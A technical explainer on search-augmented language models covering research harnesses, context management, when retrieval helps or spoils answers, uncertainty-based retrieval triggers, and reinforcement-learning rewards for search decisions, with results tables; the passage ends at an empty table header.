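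GPT-5.4 first searched for the clues, and the results included unsuitable candidates such as Norman Mailer. Betty Friedan appeared several turns later. The model read her biography, found that it matched the clues, and searched for her name with the title of her book, *The Feminine Mystique*. One result quoted her as crediting the New York Public Library, but the extract ended before naming the room. The model opened that document and found the answer, the Frederick Lewis Allen Room.

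Harnesses differ in what they return when a model opens a document. In OpenResearcher, an open-source harness, the model scrolls through the text 50 lines at a time or searches it for a phrase. In Tongyi DeepResearch's harness, a second model reads the document and returns a summary with the relevant evidence. A summary is easier to use, but the main model depends on what the second model included.

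The model must also decide when it has enough evidence. In the basic loop, it does so by answering. In June 2026, Google introduced a framework that checks whether the evidence is sufficient in a separate step. As Rashtchian and Juan describe it, a planner chooses which sources to consult, a rewriter turns the request into several queries, and a search component runs them. A "Sufficient Context Agent" then compares the request with the retrieved text and a rough draft of the answer. If something is missing, the agent describes it, and the rewriter uses that description to write new queries.

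In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first round finds the medications and the diet but nothing on allergies, and an ordinary pipeline would have returned that incomplete answer. The check detects the gap and generates new search terms, such as "rashes" or "adverse events", and the second round finds the missing information.

Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than standard RAG on factuality datasets. The comparison changes the planning, the rewriting and the check together, so it doesn't measure how much the check contributes. The check can also wrongly accept the evidence, which ends the search too soon, or wrongly reject it, which makes the user wait for another round.

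### Keeping the context from filling up

Every result stays in the history, so a long search can fill the context window. Most of the text comes from search results that the model never opens. In Liu and Zhu's tests, extracts from search results took up 66–85% of the context, while opened documents took up only 2–16%. One model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, failed to give an answer in 38% of its runs, nearly always because it had filled its context window.

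Vuong and colleagues designed their harness, CORE, to return less text. It retrieves 300 candidate passages, each up to 1,024 tokens long because a retriever needs some context to identify what a passage is about. A reranker then selects at most ten passages and uses the same word-by-word comparison to choose the best extract from each, roughly a tenth of the passage's length. If an extract has already appeared in the history, CORE replaces it with a short reference. The model can also request more text from any document it has found, and CORE returns the most relevant passage and a neighbouring one.

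They compared CORE with two other harnesses, using the same passage index for all three. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Documents searched | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (830 questions) | 100,000 | 84.70 | 91.45 | 94.94 |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia (232 questions) | 6 million | 30.17 | 42.67 | 51.29 |
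| BrowseComp-Plus with the ClimbMix collection (57 questions) | 553 million | 50.88 | 56.14 | 68.42 |

The harness clearly matters, since the model was the same throughout. But CORE's lead over OpenResearcher depends on the model and the collection. With Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B on BrowseComp-Plus, CORE scored 80.12% and OpenResearcher 79.88%, a difference of two questions out of 830. On the largest collection, CORE led by only seven questions.

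Vuong and colleagues also added CORE's parts one at a time, using the Tongyi model on BrowseComp-Plus. The model answered 4.58% of questions without any tools, 62.61% with plain passage search, 70.84% with reranking and short extracts, and 80.12% with context management. The last step gave the model its only way to open a document, so some of the nine-point gain probably came from reading further rather than from saving space.

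Other methods shorten the history after it has grown. *RECAP* (2026) starts a fresh context with the question, a summary of the work so far and the last few steps. Its prompt presents the summary as another agent's work. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) replaces all but the most recent results with placeholders but keeps the model's reasoning. The model can reopen any page it needs. Vuong and colleagues note that masking's effect on accuracy depends on the agent and the retriever.

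*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) compared five ways of summarising or discarding history, using Qwen3.5-397B. On BrowseComp, the test from which BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions, accuracy rose from 35.0% with the basic loop to between 43.8% and 46.6%. The model also made about two to three times as many tool calls, so at least part of the benefit may come from room to search longer.

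### What repeated attempts gain and lose

The main advantage of the loop is that a model can try again. Suppose one attempt at a hop, such as finding the valve's supplier, succeeds with probability 0.6. If the model detects when it has failed and makes a second, independent attempt, the probability of completing the hop rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The benefit grows with the length of the chain. For a question with three such hops, the probability of completing all of them rises from 0.6³, or about 0.22, to 0.84³, or about 0.59.

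In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because the same model writes both queries from nearly the same history and sends them to the same retriever. If the second attempt succeeds only 20% of the time after the first has failed, the probability of success is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 for one hop and 0.31 for three.

In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in 26,482 search runs. Consecutive queries had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.237 for queries from unrelated runs. Of the ten documents each search returned, an average of 7.6 were new in the second search, 6.6 in the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. More than half of the documents the model opened came up again in later searches, often as the top result.

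Chen and colleagues trained a retriever that uses the main question, the model's latest reasoning and its earlier queries as well as the current query. On BrowseComp-Plus, the search agent answered 49.2% of questions correctly with this retriever and 45.3% with a version that used only the current query. The gain was useful, but most of the failures remained.

Liu and Zhu's results also show that a model's successive searches are far from independent attempts. GLM 5.1 had found at least one answer-bearing document by its fifth search in 51.9% of runs. If each further group of five searches had the same independent chance of success, that figure would reach 97% after 25 searches, but none of the six models exceeded 86.0%, however long it searched. Repetitive queries explain only part of this gap, because some questions are harder than others and many runs end before 25 searches.

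The loop can also build on a mistake. Suppose the archive contains an old recall notice for a different valve, and the first search returns that one. The model then looks up the wrong supplier, finds a genuine contact page and answers with the wrong director, even though every search after the first worked correctly. A sufficiency check might not catch the error, because the documents do support an answer.

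GLM 5.1 made this kind of mistake on a question whose answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM took this to mean that the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and made every other clue fit. It answered with a Himalayan bird after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another and reached Idaho in 37 searches.

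A search agent sometimes does better by starting again than by continuing. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes an agent that deletes its entire search history when the context reaches a set size, keeping only the question and a brief description of the task. This raised its accuracy on BrowseComp from 47.03% to 57.61%. According to the paper, a full context often results from a poor plan made early on. Although restarting loses evidence, it also removes the mistaken assumption behind the searches, so the next attempt is closer to an independent one.

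## Deciding whether a search is needed

A search can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Whether a search is worth making depends on three probabilities. Let p be the chance that the model would answer correctly without searching, c the chance that searching corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that searching spoils a right one. The net gain from a search is then:

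G = (1 − p) × c − p × s

The model should search if G × V > C, where G is how much the search would raise the probability of a right answer, V is the value of a right answer, and C is the money and waiting time the search takes.

Suppose that searching corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers and makes 3% of its right answers wrong. If the model gets 90% of answers right unaided, searching raises its accuracy by 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. If it gets only 30% right, the gain is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.271, or 27.1 points. If a right answer is worth a dollar and a search costs two cents, the model should search when its unaided accuracy is 30% but not when it is 90%.

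Spoiled answers matter more as models improve, because there are more right answers to spoil. At the rates above, the gain from searching falls to zero when unaided accuracy reaches 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.03), or about 93%. Above that, searching lowers accuracy. If searching spoiled 10% of right answers instead of 3%, the threshold would be 80%.

Researchers can measure these rates by asking each question with and without retrieval. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) measures one kind of spoiling by taking the questions a model answers correctly unaided and counting how many it gets wrong after reading an outdated document. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) reports all four outcomes for GPT-3 on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. With retrieval, the model read one Wikipedia paragraph per question.

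| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Of every 100 questions, the model answered 34 correctly without retrieval. Retrieval corrected 17 of the 66 wrong answers (26%) and spoiled 10 of the 34 right ones (29%), for a net gain of 7 percentage points. The quality of the retrieved paragraph explains much of the difference. It contained the answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected and only 14% of those it spoiled.

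The table shows how much a model could gain by deciding question by question whether to retrieve. GPT-3 answered 34% of the questions correctly when it never retrieved and 41% when it always did. With perfect decisions about when to retrieve, it would have reached 51% while retrieving for only 17% of the questions. Today's rates will differ, because GPT-3 is an old model and one retrieved paragraph is not much evidence.

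Over-search is searching when the expected improvement in the answer is too small to justify it. Under-search is answering from stored knowledge when the expected improvement would have justified a search. A search that finds nothing is not over-search if it had a good chance of helping. A poor document collection lowers c and raises s, which should lead a model to search less, but models search more when the documents are noisy, according to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026).

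### Early signals

A system has to estimate p, c and s for each new question. Most methods estimate only p and search when the estimate falls below a threshold, which the builder tunes on sample questions. This works if c and s are about the same for every question, but they often vary.

Mallen and colleagues estimated p from the popularity of the question's subject, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 got 19% right, only slightly more than the 15% a much smaller model got. Their program retrieved documents only when popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. The best version got 46.5% of PopQA questions right, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. However, this approach works only for questions with one identifiable subject,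 and popularity doesn't measure what a particular model has learned.

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method that uses the model's own word probabilities to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence, and FLARE keeps it if every token has a probability above a threshold. Otherwise FLARE searches, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. The draft also serves as the query, so a mistake in it could bring back misleading pages. In one example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. To avoid searching for such mistakes, FLARE either removes the low-probability words from the query or turns them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

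A model can assign a word low probability even when it knows the relevant fact, because it could phrase that fact in more than one way. *DRAGIN* (2024) ignores uncertainty about common function words. It also uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, to decide when to search and which words to use in the query. Many commercial services do not reveal attention weights, so DRAGIN cannot run on them.

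In *Self-RAG* (2023), the model's learned markers call for retrieval and also grade whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports what the model has written. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) decides before the model starts writing, using a small classifier to predict whether a question needs no retrieval, one search or several. The classifier's training labels were assigned automatically, based partly on which of the three approaches had produced a right answer.

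*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 such methods, using Llama-3.1-8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Many of the simplest methods used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The table gives results for single-fact questions (TriviaQA) and multi-hop questions (2WikiMultihopQA).

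| Method | TriviaQA accuracy | Searches per question | 2Wiki accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6% | 0 | 31.8% | 0 |
| Always search once | 61.0% | 1 | 37.4% | 1 |
| Mean entropy | 65.0% | 0.30 | 37.8% | 0.93 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 62.8% | 0.54 | 45.4% | 2.64 |
| FLARE | 64.8% | 1.39 | 42.4% | 2.85 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6% | 2.06 | 45.6% | 2.92 |

On TriviaQA, always searching did worse than never searching. Using mean entropy to decide when to search beat both, with searches for fewer than a third of the questions. DRAGIN got eight more questions right out of 500 but made about seven times as many searches.

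Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the simple methods as comparable to the complex ones on multi-hop questions, which seems generous given the gap of nearly eight points on 2Wiki. On that dataset, high entropy triggered a search for 93% of questions, usually with good reason, but the program stopped after one search, while the complex methods could search again. The complex methods' triggers were not necessarily better. DRAGIN's trigger poorly predicted whether the model could answer unaided, and its advantage on 2Wiki probably came from making more searches.

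### Scoring each step of reasoning

These triggers are awkward to use with reasoning models. A reasoning model may write more than 12,000 tokens before answering, so searching after every sentence would be slow, and many providers hide the token probabilities that FLARE needs. Guo, Wu and Yiu designed REALM-RETRIEVE to work without those probabilities (*When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, 2026). It is rule-triggered retrieval, but they trained the rule instead of setting it by hand.

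A small classifier first splits the model's reasoning into steps, each of which completes one inference. The average step is 127 tokens long. The program then gives each step an uncertainty score:

RSUS = 0.40 × U_verb + 0.35 × U_ent + 0.25 × U_cons

- U_verb comes from stated confidence. The program asks the model to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that its current conclusion is correct.
- U_ent measures how well the document collection covers the people, places and things named in the step. The program searches for each name and computes the entropy of the BM25 scores. High entropy suggests that coverage is thin or ambiguous.
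- U_cons measures agreement. At important steps, the program has the model write three alternative continuations and checks how much they differ.

The published definition of U_verb is the model's stated confidence divided by 100, so the score rises with confidence. In the worked example, however, high values indicate uncertainty, so the intended term is presumably one minus that quotient.

In the example, the model has to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. When the model recalls that the wall fell in 1989, U_verb is 0.31, and the program does not search. When the model names *Driving Miss Daisy* as the film, U_verb is 0.68 and U_ent is 0.81, and the program searches. A second search finds the director. IRCoT, which searches after every sentence, makes four searches for the same question, including some for well-known facts.

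A small neural network combines the score with the question, the current step and the record of earlier searches, and the program searches if the network's output exceeds 0.65. Guo and colleagues trained this network with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for each search and for the delay, much like the rule at the start of this section. (Similar rewards can train a language model to make the decision itself.) As in Search-o1, the program pauses the model to insert condensed evidence, but only at the end of a step.

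The method was tested on MuSiQue with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. F1 is a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. Search-R1 trains the model itself to search.

| Method | F1 | Searches per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7 | 0 | 12.4 |
| One search before answering | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
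| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| REALM-RETRIEVE | 71.2 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

It scored 71.8 on HotpotQA with 1.9 searches and 69.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA with 1.7. Its average score over the three datasets was 10.1 points higher than that of a single search. With the full DeepSeek-R1 model, its score on MuSiQue rose to 77.8.

The best evidence that timing matters comes from a version of REALM-RETRIEVE that replaced the uncertainty score with random numbers. It made the same number of searches, 1.8 per question, but F1 fell from 71.2 to 62.7. Removing stated confidence lowered F1 by 2.8 points, removing the coverage measure lowered it by 2.1, and removing the agreement measure lowered it by 0.9. The trained component that writes the queries also helped, since removing it lowered F1 by 1.8 points.

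An analysis of 847 failed questions shows why estimating p alone is not enough. In 43%, the collection did not contain the needed information. The model may well have been right to be uncertain, but c was close to zero, so searching could only add noise. Another 31% failed because a search interrupted the model while it was still exploring approaches and made it settle on a hypothesis too early. The remaining 26% had badly worded queries.

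Stated confidence may also be a weaker guide over long runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. This problem rarely arose for REALM-RETRIEVE, because it made three or more searches for only 4.7% of MuSiQue questions.

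### Choosing between retrieving and thinking

*To Retrieve or To Think?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoCtx, a system that compares the model's latest reasoning with the evidence collected so far and searches if the two differ greatly. EvoCtx does not measure confidence.

The program starts with one search and then runs eight rounds. In each round, a small reasoning model writes out what it thinks is needed next. The program computes an embedding of this text and of every item it already has, namely the question, any sub-questions and the retrieved passages. It measures the distance between two embeddings as one minus their cosine similarity, so texts on the same subject are close to zero apart. It then calculates a score from three distances:

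score = max{ min(d_near / 0.3, d_cent / 0.2), d_90 / 0.4 }

Here d_near is the distance from the reasoning to the closest item, d_cent is the distance to the average of all items, and d_90 is the distance that 90% of the items fall within. If the score is 1 or more, the program retrieves new passages. Otherwise it "thinks", meaning a second model writes a new sub-question to guide later searches but adds no evidence.

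Suppose the three distances are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.38. Dividing each by its threshold gives 1.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The smaller of the first two ratios is 0.9. The score is the larger of that and the third ratio, which is 0.95. Because the score is below 1, the program selects thinking rather than searching. If the third distance, d_90, were 0.42 instead, the score would be 1.05 and the program would search.

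On MultiHop-RAG, EvoCtx got 74.6% of answers exactly right. IterDRAG, which searches in every round, got 59.8%, and a single search got 36.7%. EvoCtx averaged 3.2 searches per question and IterDRAG averaged 8.0. But EvoCtx used more tokens, 27,500 per question compared with 18,200, because of the reasoning it does between searches. It would save money only where searches are expensive relative to tokens.

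Much of EvoCtx's lead comes from something other than choosing when to search. A version that searched in every round still got 71.1%, 3.5 points less than the full system. A version that followed the reasoning model's stated choice between retrieving and thinking did worse, at 68.4%. That model has only 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might choose better.

The researchers also compared EvoCtx's decisions with those of an "oracle" that had access to the correct answer. The decisions matched 71.9% of the time. In 6.1% of cases EvoCtx kept reasoning when the oracle would have searched, and in the remaining 22% it searched unnecessarily. But the oracle used the same distance measure, so the agreement does not show that distance is a good measure of whether a search is needed. The measure can go wrong, as in the valve example, where the thought "find the director of Tarnbrook Fittings"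 is close to a recall notice that names Tarnbrook Fittings but not its director.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the thresholds. On 100 test questions, raising all three by 0.1 lowered accuracy from 72% to 64%. The main results used the setting that scored best on those questions, so the headline score may be slightly too high.

### When a model declines to search

In model-driven search, the model decides without an explicit score whether to search, and its choices may reveal something about what it can do unaided. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, where a search can supply a formula or a similar solved problem. They told Llama-3.1-8B that it could search if it needed to look something up. The test sets were GSM8K, with 1,319 school word problems, and MATH-500, with 500 harder competition problems.

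| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no search | 82.1% | 44.2% |
| One search before reasoning | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| Model decides whether to search | 83.2% | 50.6% |
| Same, counting only problems where it did not search | 84.2% | 63.7% |

Letting the model decide whether to search raised accuracy by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 6.4 points on MATH-500. The model searched for 7.0% of GSM8K problems and 38.8% of MATH-500 problems, and it was most accurate on the problems where it did not search. On MATH-500, its accuracy on those problems was 19.5 points above the no-search baseline. Shakya and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can assess its own knowledge.

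The 19.5-point figure compares accuracy on the problems where the model did not search with accuracy on all the problems, and the first group was easier. The model searched on 14.0% of the problems at the lowest difficulty level and 60.4% at the highest. The reported counts allow a fairer comparison. On the 194 MATH-500 problems where the model searched, it corrected 25 of the baseline's wrong answers but got wrong 25 that the baseline had got right. The baseline must therefore have solved about 30% of these problems and about 53% of the other 306, so about nine of the 19.5 points come from the problems being easier.

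The rest is a real improvement on the same problems, from 53% to 64%, but retrieved text cannot have caused it because the model retrieved nothing for them. The instructions differed between the two conditions, and mentioning a search tool may have led the model to work more carefully. An experiment that gave the same instructions with the tool disabled would help settle this.

The baseline solved 30% of the problems where the model searched and 53% of the others, which suggests that the model searched when it was more likely to fail. It may have been responding to the limits of its own knowledge, or only to problems that look hard to anyone. Differences in the published difficulty level alone would predict baseline scores of about 38% and 48%. The actual gap is more than twice as wide, so the decision to search carried some information beyond the difficulty level. But there are only five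 levels, and problems within a level vary, so this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. GSM8K showed hardly any sign of self-knowledge, since the baseline solved 79% of the problems where the model searched and 82% of those where it did not.

Even when the model had some sense of its weaknesses, searching did not fix them. Searches corrected as many answers as they spoiled on MATH-500, and on GSM8K they corrected 6 and spoiled 16. In one of the successes, the baseline assumed that x⁴ + 4 could not be factored, while the searching model looked up the identity that factors it and got the right answer. But an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may often fail to apply what it finds, and a low p does not justify searching if c is also low.

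### Facts that have changed

Confidence signals are particularly unreliable for facts that have changed since a model was trained. The model learned the old fact well, so it gives the outdated answer with high confidence.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested this with 3,511 questions about roles that change hands, such as heads of government and football coaches. For example, they asked Llama-2, whose training data ends in 2022, who coaches the football club PSG in 2026. The right answer was Luis Enrique, but the model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left the club before the training data ended.

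Each signal's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For questions about years after the cutoff, signals based on confidence, consistency or the likely correctness of the answer averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 across six models. Some of these signals are computed directly from the model's internal activity, so access to the model's internals does not solve the problem by itself.

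The researchers did much better with a "drift probe", a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a fact had changed since the training cutoff. Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. A model cannot have learned about events after its training ended, so the probe presumably detects signs that a fact was likely to change. It has only been shown to work on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and using it requires access to the model's weights.

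A model may also give an outdated answer even though it has learned the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) shows that a model can store both versions of a fact in its weights and still give the older one by default. A search could correct the answer, even though the model isn't missing the fact.

Other questions have answers that change by the day, such as the price of gold. The wording of these questions often shows that a search is needed. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave commercial models 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended, and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it did.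 For nearly half of the news questions, it answered that it did not have enough information without searching for it, which is a clear case of under-search.

The better models succeeded partly by responding to words such as "2025" or "latest", which appeared in 58% of the news questions and only one of the general ones. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of news questions with such a word and 82% of those without. For Grok 4 Fast, the figures were 99% and 77%. Even without such words, both models searched far more often for news than for general knowledge, so they were also responding to something else. But a question like "Who coaches PSG?" gives no hint of time, and the model may be confident of its answer.

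A builder can correct for this by estimating how likely a fact is to have changed. Elbadry and colleagues used the formula 1 − e^(−ρt), where ρ is how many times a year a role changed hands in the past and t is the years since the model's cutoff. Checking the 20% of answers with the highest estimates found 49% of the outdated ones. Ranking the answers by entropy instead found 45%, and ranking them by the drift probe found 63%.

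Suppose a model is 95% confident about who coaches a club that has changed coaches every two years on average. If searching corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 3% of right ones wrong, the rule gives a gain of −0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the model should not search if its information is current. A year after the cutoff, however, the chance that the coach has changed is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The chance that the model's answer is still right falls to about 0.95 × 0.61, or 58%, and the gain from searching rises to 15 points.

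## Training a model to search

Most methods for timing a search leave the language model unchanged and add an external rule. Training instead changes the model's weights so that it makes better decisions itself. The model can learn by copying examples of good searches, but these are hard to collect in large numbers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them. The model attempts each question, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

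*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to search this way. As in Search-o1, the model writes queries between two markers while it reasons, and the program inserts the results. Here, the results are the top three passages, which are not condensed. The instructions explain this format but recommend no strategy, and the model may search any number of times or not at all.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It includes no bonus for well-worded queries and no penalty for unnecessary ones.

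### The objective and the mask

Training adjusts the model π to maximise this quantity:

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL[π(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R)]

Here x is a question, R is the search engine, and y is a complete attempt, including the search results. The first term is the average reward, here the share of attempts that end in a right answer. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from π_ref, a reference copy of the model. D_KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. Training needs only the score of each attempt, so it works even though no one can compute a gradient through a search engine.

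An attempt mixes text the model wrote with text the search engine returned. Ordinary training would adjust the probability of every token, which would partly teach the model to imitate Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues therefore masked the retrieved tokens, so the model still reads them but only the tokens it wrote count in the update. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% over seven datasets with the mask and 34.3% without it.

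Training also needs an "advantage" for each attempt, meaning how much better it scored than expected. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the average score of several attempts at the same question. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster, but its reward eventually collapsed, while PPO stayed stable. GRPO still scored about a point higher in three of their four comparisons. In the fourth, PPO scored eight points higher and produced their best model.

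### How much training helped

They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and gave them a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. The tests covered three single-fact datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) and four multi-hop ones (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle). The table gives the average percentage of answers in each group that exactly matched a reference answer. A base model has had no training in following instructions.

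| Method | 7B, single-fact | 7B, multi-hop | 3B, single-fact | 3B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 22.7 | 14.6 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| One search before answering | 44.2 | 20.0 | 42.6 | 15.2 |
| IRCoT | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.8 | 16.1 |
| Search-o1 | 24.2 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 20.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 34.6 | 22.4 | 28.5 | 18.7 |
| Search-R1, from the base model | 52.5 | 36.1 | 47.6 | 17.4 |
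| Search-R1, from the instruction-tuned model | 46.7 | 32.5 | 42.1 | 25.3 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, a single search beat both IRCoT and Search-o1, even on multi-hop questions. Search-o1 had beaten a single search by about ten points with a 32-billion-parameter model, so small models probably can't search well from instructions alone. They did search well after training. Across all seven datasets, the better version of Search-R1 scored 41% higher than a single search with the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% higher with a 3-billion-parameter model, in relative terms.

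Some of that lead has little to do with searching. The row for reinforcement learning without search shows a model trained on the same questions without a search tool. It got 29.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 13.4% for the untrained model. It can hardly have learned that many new facts, and more likely learned to give short answers in the form that exact matching accepts. The single-search system had no such training. A fairer test would train that system's answering model too. Until someone does that, the 16-point lead on multi-hop questions is an upper estimate of what learning to search contributed. These results also come from small models in March 2025, so they are little guide to how much current commercial models would gain.

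### Why rewarding only the answer encourages extra searches

Jin and colleagues noticed that their model searched more as training went on. This helped it answer harder questions, but the reward did not penalize unnecessary searches.

GRPO computes the advantage of attempt i from its reward r_i and the rewards of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question. The first is right after one search, the second is right after five, and the other two are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training reinforces the attempt with five searches as much as the attempt with one, including its four extra queries. (Search-R1's version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token of a long attempt gets a smaller push. But this also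 softens the correction when a long attempt is wrong.)

Easy questions don't teach the model to skip unnecessary searches either. If all four attempts are right, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the one that succeeded without searching. On harder questions, attempts that search are right more often, so training makes the model more likely to search in general.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's searches during a training run that rewarded only the answer. By step 50, the model searched in almost every attempt. Searches made after the model already had enough evidence kept rising and eventually approached half of all searches.

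The natural remedy is to penalize each search. If each search subtracts 0.05 from the reward for a right answer, the rewards in the example become 0.95, 0.75, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.22, +0.75, −0.99 and −0.99. The right answer that took fewer searches now gets the larger advantage.

But suppose the search penalty also applies to wrong answers, and all four attempts at the next, harder question fail. Two guess immediately, and two search three times first. The rewards are 0, 0, −0.15 and −0.15, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Because of the division by the standard deviation, this small penalty pushes the model toward guessing as strongly as a large one would.

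When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for searching, the number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy fell below that of answer-only training, and the run collapsed at around step 250. They also found that the right amount of searching changes during training. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a rule that suited the model early in training would be wrong later.

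### Four ways to reward the decision

Researchers have since tried to reward good search decisions as well as correct answers. Each method has to identify unnecessary searches, and the methods differ considerably in how they do so.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, first measured how often trained agents search unnecessarily. For each search an agent made, they asked the model to answer the same query from its stored knowledge and the text it already had. If it could, they counted the search as unnecessary. By this test, Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its searches on multi-hop questions. Of the steps in which it didn't search, 34% contained errors. For R1-Searcher, a similar agent, the figures were 20.2% and 63%.

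Their remedy, β-GRPO, doesn't use this test in training. It rewards a right answer only if the model was also confident in its queries, meaning that it gave every token in them a probability above 0.4. Wu and colleagues chose this signal because attempts with more confident queries tended to be more accurate, doing better in ten of 16 comparisons and equally well in the other six. But confidence in a query's wording is an odd measure of whether to search, because a model can be rewarded for a confident query about something it already knows. The method also had to start from an agent that could already search, because a model trained this way from scratch did not learn to.

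The same group's next method judges every step. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, made the model divide its work into labelled steps, each with or without a search. For a step with a search, the program puts the query to the model as a separate question with no documents. If another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges that the reply matches what the step concluded, the search was unnecessary. For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and the logic, and any error counts as under-search. The reward is:

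R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4 × A × F × (good steps / all steps)

A is 1 for a right answer and F is 1 for the correct format. A right answer in the correct format therefore earns between 1 and 1.4. In the earlier example, the one-search attempt would earn 1.4 if all its steps were good, and the wasteful attempt would earn 1.16 if only two of its five steps were good. One weakness is that a model could raise its share of good steps by adding easy ones that need no search.

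SAAS works at the level of whole questions. The model attempts each question several times, sometimes with search disabled and sometimes with it enabled. If at least two of the attempts without search are right, the question doesn't need searching, and every search in a right attempt is penalised. If none of those attempts is right but at least one with search is, the question does need searching. The program then finds the right attempt with the fewest searches and penalises only searches beyond that number. In the earlier example, the one-search attempt would receive no penalty and the five-search attempt would be penalised for four searches. When the evidence is unclear, no searches are penalised.

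The current model makes these attempts, so the test reflects what it can do at that point in training. Tang and colleagues also waited until accuracy stopped improving before they switched the penalties on. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 45.8% accuracy, compared with 40.9% when the penalties applied from the start and 42.8% when the labels were fixed before training.

*MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate query before each decision to ask the model whether it can answer the question confidently, then compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Searching after a likely "Yes" counts as over-search, and answering after a likely "No" counts as under-search. A right answer receives a reward of 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.1, depending on how many decisions agreed with the model's stated belief. This method needs no outside judge or extra attempts. But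 a model can be consistently wrong about what it knows, and its decisions would then agree with a false belief.

MetaRAG's second part remains in use after training. At each decision, the program randomly proposes either searching or answering, and the model must assess the proposal before making its own choice.

### What the new rewards achieved

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Search-R1 or the same training without the added reward, and the second is for the new method. All figures except the search counts are percentages. A dash means there are no comparable figures for that measure.

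| Method | Over-search | Under-search | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
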